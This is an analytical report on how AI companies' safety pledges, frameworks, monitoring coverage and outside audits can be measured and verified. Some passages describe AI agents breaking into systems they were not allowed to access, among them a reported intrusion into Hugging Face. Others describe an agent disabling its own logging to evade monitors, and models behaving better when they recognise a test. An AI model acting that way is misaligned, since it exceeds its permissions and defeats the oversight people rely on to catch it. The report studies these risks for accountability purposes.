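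The bottom row combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median, so most frameworks are weaker than what other companies have already promised. Stelling and colleagues describe 100% as an aspiration that may not be achievable yet. Other industries have had decades to develop methods for measuring risk, and some of the methods that AI companies need may not exist. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic kept about a third of its promises, or that it is a third of the way to being safe.

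The researchers also warn that they checked only whether a framework contained a process, not how good it was. A company could gain credit for setting a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it in time, or for promising an audit by someone without the necessary expertise or independence. The Gujarat experiment showed how much an auditor's independence can matter.

### Grades from a panel

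The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, covers more than published promises in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition's 37 indicators, grouped into six areas, include results on safety benchmarks, protection for whistleblowers, and whether outsiders test models before release.

Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer graded whole areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

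| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

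Letter grades have the same problem as any other pass line. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI lost its previous C+ by scoring 0.02 points below that.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, and their answers also gave the panel evidence that it couldn't find elsewhere. But answering is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, full marks for answering would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. That would lift xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition, from an F to a D−, but it is far too little to explain the gap between the top and bottom companies.

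The new edition kept 35 indicators from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and added two to the "current harms" area, on companies' responses to serious safety incidents and on military use. The additions are reasonable, but a lower grade in that area could now result from the new indicators, worse conduct or both. Readers can't recalculate the grade without the new indicators, because reviewers graded the area as a whole and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Grades in the other five areas are easier to compare across editions because their indicators didn't change, although the review panel also gained a member.

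An expert panel can give less weight to an indicator that a company has met only on paper, and can take account of conduct that contradicts the company's words, such as weakening earlier pledges to pause development. But nobody else can reproduce the panel's grade from the evidence. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

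The choice of evidence can change how the companies rank. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments. The index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Both results can be right, since the index covers a wide range of practices while Stelling and colleagues assessed a single document from each company.

### Raising a score by publishing more

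A company can raise all three scores by publishing more, without otherwise changing what it does. Wang and colleagues write that "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". They intended this to be fair, so that no company loses points over a rumour.

Joining an organisation can also raise a company's score. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership counted as evidence for up to two points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Two points are worth seven percentage points, so the credit for membership explains at most about a fifth of the gap.

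Adding pages of vague text wouldn't raise a company's framework score much. Google DeepMind's score on the relevant criterion fell when it changed "will" to "may" in a statement about updating its case for a model's safety. To gain points, a company has to make firm, specific promises, which outsiders can hold it to.

But a firm promise earns the same credit whether or not the company keeps it. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Conversely, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic no credit for the open-ended searches for unknown dangers it described in a 2022 research paper, because its current framework didn't commit to continuing them.

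Some of the most ambitious promises came from companies that may never have to act on them. Companies outside the five leaders in AI capabilities got the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find bold commitments easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall and scored 90% for promising yearly external audits. SaferAI, the research group that produced an earlier version of the ratings, had helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. Help from people who know the criteria gives a company an obvious advantage, though the connection doesn't show that G42's score was wrong.

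Stelling and colleagues concede that their method may overrate companies that promise much but do little, and underrate those that do more than they publish. They argue that a framework should let outsiders judge a company's plans, so one that leaves out the important parts fails even if the company manages its risks well. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of documents. They say outsiders would need independent audits to tell whether a company acts on its document.

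## AI safety pledges whose terms were changed or never fixed

An auditor can check whether a company keeps a promise only if the promise has a definite meaning that doesn't change. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made a promise that looked unusually definite, to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models.

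### Four readings of 20%

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, but didn't specify how much it had to provide each year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never explained this. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Readers who overlooked "secured to date" could also take it as 20% of whatever OpenAI had at any given time.

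Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its capacity tripled every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The table shows how much compute alignment research would get under each reading, with its share of that year's total in brackets.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of current capacity | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
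| A fixed 20 units a year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5 units a year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |

The most generous reading implies 40 times as much computing as the least generous. Even the 100 units are uncertain, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

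### What OpenAI delivered and how it restated the pledge

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. It drew on an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Most of the sources said the problems got worse after November 2023, when one of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

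These sources were anonymous and gave no total, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But the team's other leader, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team fairly clearly got much less than people expected, but it is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise, since the four years run until July 2027 and the wording did not require an even pace. If capacity triples yearly, OpenAI could satisfy the loosest reading of the promise by providing all 20 units in the final year, three years after disbanding the team. This would take about 0.7% of that year's compute.

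In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Their letter left out the pledge's words "secured to date". They asked for the current percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to keep the promise, so the company could answer yes without giving a figure.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI promised to keep allocating 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI added in the letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. The next day, Altman described it as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

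The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI's point about the team, since it called Superalignment OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, it promised the compute to "superintelligence alignment", not to safety in general, and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of current products, misuse and bias. If OpenAI now counts that existing work toward the pledge, it has broadened what the numerator includes without raising the target.

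### A third of the research budget

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers proposed that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike OpenAI's fixed amount, this minimum would grow in proportion to the budget.

The share of a budget spent on safety depends on what counts as safety. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on AI research and development, including $300 million on alignment research, $300 million on protecting its models from theft, and $400 million on monitoring how people and its own staff use them. Its safety share is 10% if only alignment research counts and 33% if all three activities do. All three can reduce harm, but a company that counted them all could meet a spending target without hiring another alignment researcher. It could also shrink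 the denominator by recording the cost of training a new model as product development.

Some work serves both safety and sales. OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a current alignment technique. The same technique makes a chatbot more useful to paying customers. An AI company could therefore truthfully call much of its ordinary product work safety, whereas Chinese firms had to misdescribe office costs to count them as research.

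In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all its computing, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units, or about 17%. Under Altman's wording, "safety efforts across the entire company", monitoring alone would meet most of the 20% pledge. Under the original wording, it would count only if it helped solve the problem of superintelligence alignment.

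### Capability thresholds as pass lines

Most AI safety promises contain no percentage. Frontier safety frameworks instead set capability thresholds, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help. Each threshold is applied to a single model, and the company itself decides whether the model has reached it.

xAI is unusual in having put a number on one of its lines. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from a campaign group called the Midas Project, reports that xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. That was an exclusion, and xAI decided on it itself. It later released another model that scored 49%. One score just inside the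 line proves nothing, because a bunching test needs many cases and an AI company releases only a few models a year.

Other companies have reworded their thresholds or the consequences of a model crossing them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traced one kind of change, clauses that let a company relax its safeguards because of what competitors do. The table combines its findings, which run to October 2025, with Gallagher's account of Anthropic's 2026 policy.

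| Company | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: apply the required safeguards or pause, except in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments | October 2024: may lower safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. February 2026: no promise to pause |
| OpenAI | 2023: no clause about competitors | April 2025: may adjust safeguards if a rival's model is equally dangerous and lacks comparable ones |
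| Google DeepMind | 2024: no clause about competitors | February 2025: adopting the safeguards may depend on whether others do. September 2025: this clause is gone, but security may be lower if public models with weaker security are just as capable |
| Meta | No earlier framework | February 2025: a model is "critical" only if the harm would not happen without "this particular model" |

Meta's threshold can change in effect even if its wording stays the same. If a rival releases a model that could help someone carry out an attack, an equally capable Meta model may no longer be what makes the attack possible. The second company to reach a dangerous capability could therefore face a looser test than the first.

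### Why a competitor's weakness may not justify one's own

Anthropic and OpenAI defend these clauses by arguing that strict safeguards on one model do little good if criminals can use another. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable. But the argument holds only if the company knows that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Companies struggle to measure even their own models, and rivals keep some safeguards secret.

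The total risk can also rise when both models are equally dangerous. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives harmful advice to people in a mental health crisis. A second chatbot with the same fault will harm more people if it reaches more users. Small increases can also add up. If ten companies in turn relax their safeguards, and each raises the total risk by 3%, an amount it considers negligible, the total ends up 34% higher (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34).

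OpenAI's clause protects against this better than Anthropic's. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, to stay more protective than the rival and to share information supporting that claim, so outsiders would at least learn that it had used the clause. Anthropic promised to press for US regulation if it lowered its safeguards, which might reduce risk later but wouldn't help anyone check its judgement.

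### OpenAI's disputed wording and its rewrite

A company can also loosen a rule by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classified as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, seemed to require models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It told critics that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

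Gallagher reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. Even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI had written it, and chose the easier reading when it had a model ready to release. It could have settled the meaning beforehand, or applied the stricter reading until it did. Google faced a similar dispute that month. It had promised in its framework to run new tests after a "material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first pointed to the existing tests of Gemini 3 Pro, then later said it had run additional tests.

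OpenAI started rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. By then its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a more dangerous level than High. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported the company's explanation that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI was also strengthening its monitoring and had paused some training for two weeks.

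In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. This counts somewhat in the company's favour, because it applied the existing threshold to its most important new model even though a rewrite was under way and a lower rating would have been more convenient.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

The expert panel behind the AI safety index concluded in summer 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute quotes reviewers who called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns may affect how much harm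 they see in the changes, but readers can check that Anthropic has removed its promise to pause.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping it are the best documented. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model lacked a dangerous ability. Crossing a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept going. A notch creates the same incentive. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to the pressure. Removing the penalty may well make Anthropic more honest in its testing, but it also removes the slowdown that the tests were supposed to trigger. Anthropic could instead have reduced the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

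Another defence, which has some merit, is that the early thresholds were unworkable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it hadn't established whether the model needed the stricter protections in its policy, and said that such tests take longer as models get closer to a threshold. It applied the protections anyway. A company can keep an imprecise threshold by treating uncertain cases as if they had crossed it, though this becomes much more expensive when crossing the threshold requires a pause.

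Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but Anthropic could have made most of it in 2023, when it already had competitors and allowed itself only a narrow emergency exception. Kaplan's reason is close to what Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024, that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient because investors wouldn't tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

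Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since expressed support for a coordinated slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that this would depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on identical and verifiable terms. A promise to pause together may be more realistic than a promise to pause alone, but no company can break it yet because the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

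### From employee-level access to a pilot

On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four research organisations. They would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed.

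Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in late September, and didn't mention the pledge. "Some" resources is less than an employee's access, but OpenAI called this a first phase and could still meet Altman's pledge later.

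### Applying the tests for honest revision

The company made each of these changes itself, so the most important questions are whether it did so before the old terms became inconvenient and whether outsiders can still check its conduct against those terms.

| Change | Made before the old terms became inconvenient? | Can outsiders check conduct against the old terms? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI widens the 20% pledge, 2024 | No, it followed reports of a shortfall | Not without figures for the compute used |
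| OpenAI adds a competitor clause, 2025 | For cybersecurity, yes: its first High model came ten months later | Partly, if OpenAI announces each use as promised |
| OpenAI interprets its High safeguards narrowly, 2026 | No, it did so when releasing the model | Yes, by comparing the framework with its safety report |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, 2026 | Unclear | Only if Anthropic publishes enough test results |
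| OpenAI offers evaluators partial access, 2026 | No, it came two months after the pledge | Yes, OpenAI described the access |

OpenAI's handling of its 20% pledge is the worst of these cases. After reports of a shortfall, OpenAI broadened what counted toward the pledge but kept the target at 20%, and it gave the senators no figure for either version.

Anthropic's change is harder to judge. It replaced the policy openly and gave reasons, but outsiders could not tell an honest revision from one made to avoid an imminent pause unless Anthropic showed that none of the models it was then developing would have triggered a pause. Gallagher also criticizes its response to SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much vaguer document to comply with it. That left the detailed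 policy voluntary, so Anthropic could drop the pause without breaking the law.

There is too little evidence to judge Google DeepMind or Meta. Google DeepMind removed its broadest competitor clause after seven months, which made its promise firmer. Its reasons for adding and then removing the clause are unknown. Williams and colleagues describe only Meta's original framework, so their account can't confirm the panel's claim that Meta later weakened it.

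OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework should be easier to assess because the company has already classified the model Astra under the old version. If OpenAI publishes how the new version would classify Astra, and which safeguards each version requires, readers can see whether the threshold has moved.

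## Whether an indicator can verify an AI safety commitment

Even if AI companies stopped changing definitions, outsiders would need a way to check their figures. Verification means using evidence a company doesn't control to establish whether it has kept a commitment. A percentage can summarise that evidence, but it can't verify a commitment without it.

### Five conditions

The experience of hospitals, factories and regulators suggests that verification needs five things:

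1. The company fixes its definitions before the results are known, including what counts as a case, a pass and an exclusion.
2. Someone keeps a complete register of cases, so that a failure can't vanish from the denominator.
3. An outsider takes the measurements, or repeats a random share of them without warning.
4. The outsider has enough access to records, systems and staff to check the register and the measurements.
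5. A miss or a false report has a consequence, such as a fine, a delayed release or a published finding that the company can't suppress.

The terms of OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power were vague, outsiders had no figures to check, and breaking the promise carried no penalty.

Meeting four conditions may not be enough. An auditor with full access learns little from a register that omits failures, and even a flawless audit has little effect if the company can withhold the report.

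### Monitoring 99.9% of what AI agents do

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a programming terminal, instead of only answering questions. In August 2026 OpenAI set a goal of extending its safety monitoring to all workloads with tool access. An obvious indicator of progress is the share of agent runs with tool access that are monitored, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task.

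Suppose a company's agents make 10 million runs in a month and the company monitors 99.9% of them, leaving 10,000 unmonitored. Suppose also that in 100 of the 10 million runs, an agent breaks into a system it was not supposed to access. If the unmonitored runs are a random sample, there is about a 90% chance that all 100 break-ins occurred in monitored runs (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

But the unseen runs are unlikely to be a random sample. A research team may start an experiment on new machines before anyone has installed the monitor, or managers may exempt a secret project. An agent that can break into other systems may also be able to switch off its own logging. In the worst case, all 100 break-ins are among the 10,000 unseen runs, and a company with 99.9% coverage detects none of them.

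The percentage also depends on whether the company counts runs or time. If monitored runs last five minutes on average and unmonitored ones last three days, a company that monitors 99.9% of runs is monitoring only 54% of the time its agents spend working.

The denominator is the hardest part to check. A monitor has no record of a run that never reached it, so the list of all runs has to come from somewhere else, such as the system that assigns chips to jobs. An auditor could add up the chip-hours of every listed run and compare the total with the hours the chips were busy. A large gap would suggest missing runs, just as gaps in the NHS's monthly figures revealed unreported removals from its waiting list.

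The company also decides what "tool access" means. If it monitored 9.5 million of the 10 million runs, its coverage would be 95%. It could report 99.9% by deciding that about 490,000 of the unmonitored runs used tools too limited to count.

Coverage also doesn't show how much misbehaviour the monitor detects. If a monitor catches 60% of the break-ins it sees, it will still miss 40 out of 100 at 100% coverage. An outsider can measure the detection rate by staging misbehaviour without telling the monitoring team and counting how often the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI has already run a stress test of its monitors with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, the two have preliminarily agreed on a broader test but still have to settle its scope. A detection rate from such a test would be more useful than reporting coverage to another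 decimal place.

### The share of safety tests passed

Suppose a company promises to put every new version of its models through a fixed set of safety tests, and reports that at least 99.9% of the test records show a pass. An auditor can't redo all the tests, but a random sample can support a strong claim. If a fraction *p* of the records are really failures, the chance of finding none in *n* random draws is:

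(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1%, the chance of finding no failures drops below 5% once the auditor has checked 2,995 records. So an auditor who finds no failures in about 3,000 records can claim at least 99.9% compliance with 95% confidence, meaning that if compliance were any lower, a sample with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. The number of records needed rises steeply as the claimed compliance rate increases.

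| Compliance the auditor wants to claim | Random cases to check, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

The required sample is almost the same size for a register of 100,000 records as for one of 10 million, so this kind of audit is cheap for a large company. If one of the 3,000 sampled records failed, the audit would support a claim of only about 99.8%.

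All of this depends on the register being complete. Suppose engineers deleted the records of 2,000 failed tests and ran the tests again, leaving a register of 200,000 records, all of them genuine passes. The true failure rate is about 1%, ten times the rate the auditor thinks the sample has ruled out. A bigger sample won't help, since the auditor could check all 200,000 records and still find nothing wrong.

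Sampling also suits frequent events better than rare ones. If a company releases four models a year and promises an outside review of each, the auditor should check all four. For agent runs, even a true compliance rate of 99.9% would allow 10,000 failures in 10 million runs. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the auditor would want to rule out a failure rate above roughly one in a million, which would take about three million sampled runs with no failures.

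A high pass rate may also mean the tests were easy. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, says it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to systems of many agents, because more things can vary.

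A company can make its results look better by training a model on the questions it knows evaluators will ask. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping the questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### Models that recognise a test

Even if the company never sees the questions, the model can still recognise a test, because test scenarios often look artificial. The names may be generic, or the opportunity to misbehave may be suspiciously convenient. If the model behaves better whenever it notices a test, its score won't reflect its behaviour in use, just as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in emissions tests than on the road.

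Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of real situations of a certain kind, but never when it detects a test, and it detects 90% of tests. Evaluators who run 3,000 tests should expect about six failures instead of 60, and would report a failure rate of about 0.2%. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error without correcting this underestimate.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that if it were shown one test and one real case, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

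That model is well over a year old, and newer ones may be better at it. The experiment also asked the models directly, so it doesn't show that they wonder about this unprompted or behave differently when they suspect a test. Still, evaluators can't assume that a model takes their scenarios for real. In a review of Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak and recommended deeper investigation of this "evaluation awareness".

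One response is to rely less on tests and more on records of real work, where models have no test to recognise. Apollo Research, another evaluator, plans to do some of this at OpenAI. Besides checking test results, it will assess whether models have tried to subvert their developers' safeguards during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. This makes monitoring coverage more important, because auditors can only examine runs that were recorded.

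### What a full audit would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for checking AI companies' claims. Outside auditors would verify what a company says about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, because a model can do harm inside the company without going on sale.

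The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on what the company provides; mostly about particular systems | The best of existing practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
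| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If AAL-4 isn't feasible, no auditor can currently guarantee that a company's register of cases is complete. Comparing chip-hours and interviewing staff can make it harder to conceal a category of runs, but a determined company might still manage it.

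Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access to include the insides of models, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power. An auditor who could see how computing power was allocated could have determined how much OpenAI's Superalignment team received, but not which reading of the pledge was right. Auditors would also set their own criteria instead of confirming measures the company had picked. Their conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, which is sensible because the product can change within days.

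To keep auditors independent, the proposal calls for disclosure of their financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues treat the problem of who pays auditors as unsolved and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version.

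Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted the plan. The plan's claims about demand for audits are therefore worth checking carefully, but it would also subject those organisations to much stricter rules than they face now.

### The White House Accord

The Accord that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026 contains a much simpler version of the same idea. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

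1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the agreement imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, names no auditors and sets no technical standard for what they must test. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The four layers, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), don't require anyone to publish an auditor's findings.

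On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps, Reuters reported. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. They are to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for the board committee to meet by then.

The dates make the Accord easier to check. From January, anyone can ask each company which auditor it hired, and a company without an answer will have missed the deadline. But if all six have hired one, the result will be "100% compliance" regardless of what the auditors are allowed to see. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), who heads an audit firm, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor", because the Accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence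 means. Her firm sells this kind of assessment, so she has an interest in strict professional standards, but her description of the gap is accurate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Of the two companies that pledged to host outside evaluators, Anthropic has offered the more generous terms so far. It announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. A month later, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

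| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with no company veto; it can publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions whose effect it can explain |
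| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, and the tests OpenAI uses to check their alignment | Not its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The company chose the evaluator in every case. This matters less if the evaluator is willing to criticise the company, as METR has been. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that its models posed little risk of dangerously automating AI research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. A published pass rate from that survey would have hidden these problems.

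But a company can choose differently next time. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had previously worked with the institute. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if it charges nothing.

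Payment creates a more direct conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that an evaluator hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it could meet that test and still have a valuable relationship to protect. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which removes the fee but limits the work to what donors will support.

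### Who can speak and what they can publish

The right to publish was the main point of dispute. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text. The companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator may soon work for a rival and the details that show whether a model is dangerous can also be trade secrets.

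A company could also use its right to redact to hide an embarrassing fact. Anthropic's rule lets METR object publicly to a redaction without revealing the hidden text, which is a good compromise. Apollo Research can likewise explain how redactions make its conclusions harder to assess, and OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Conversations with staff are more restricted at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee outside the approved group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects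 that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

These limits matter for the register of cases because an employee is often the only person who can tell an auditor that a list is incomplete. Staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the episode could discourage others from speaking.

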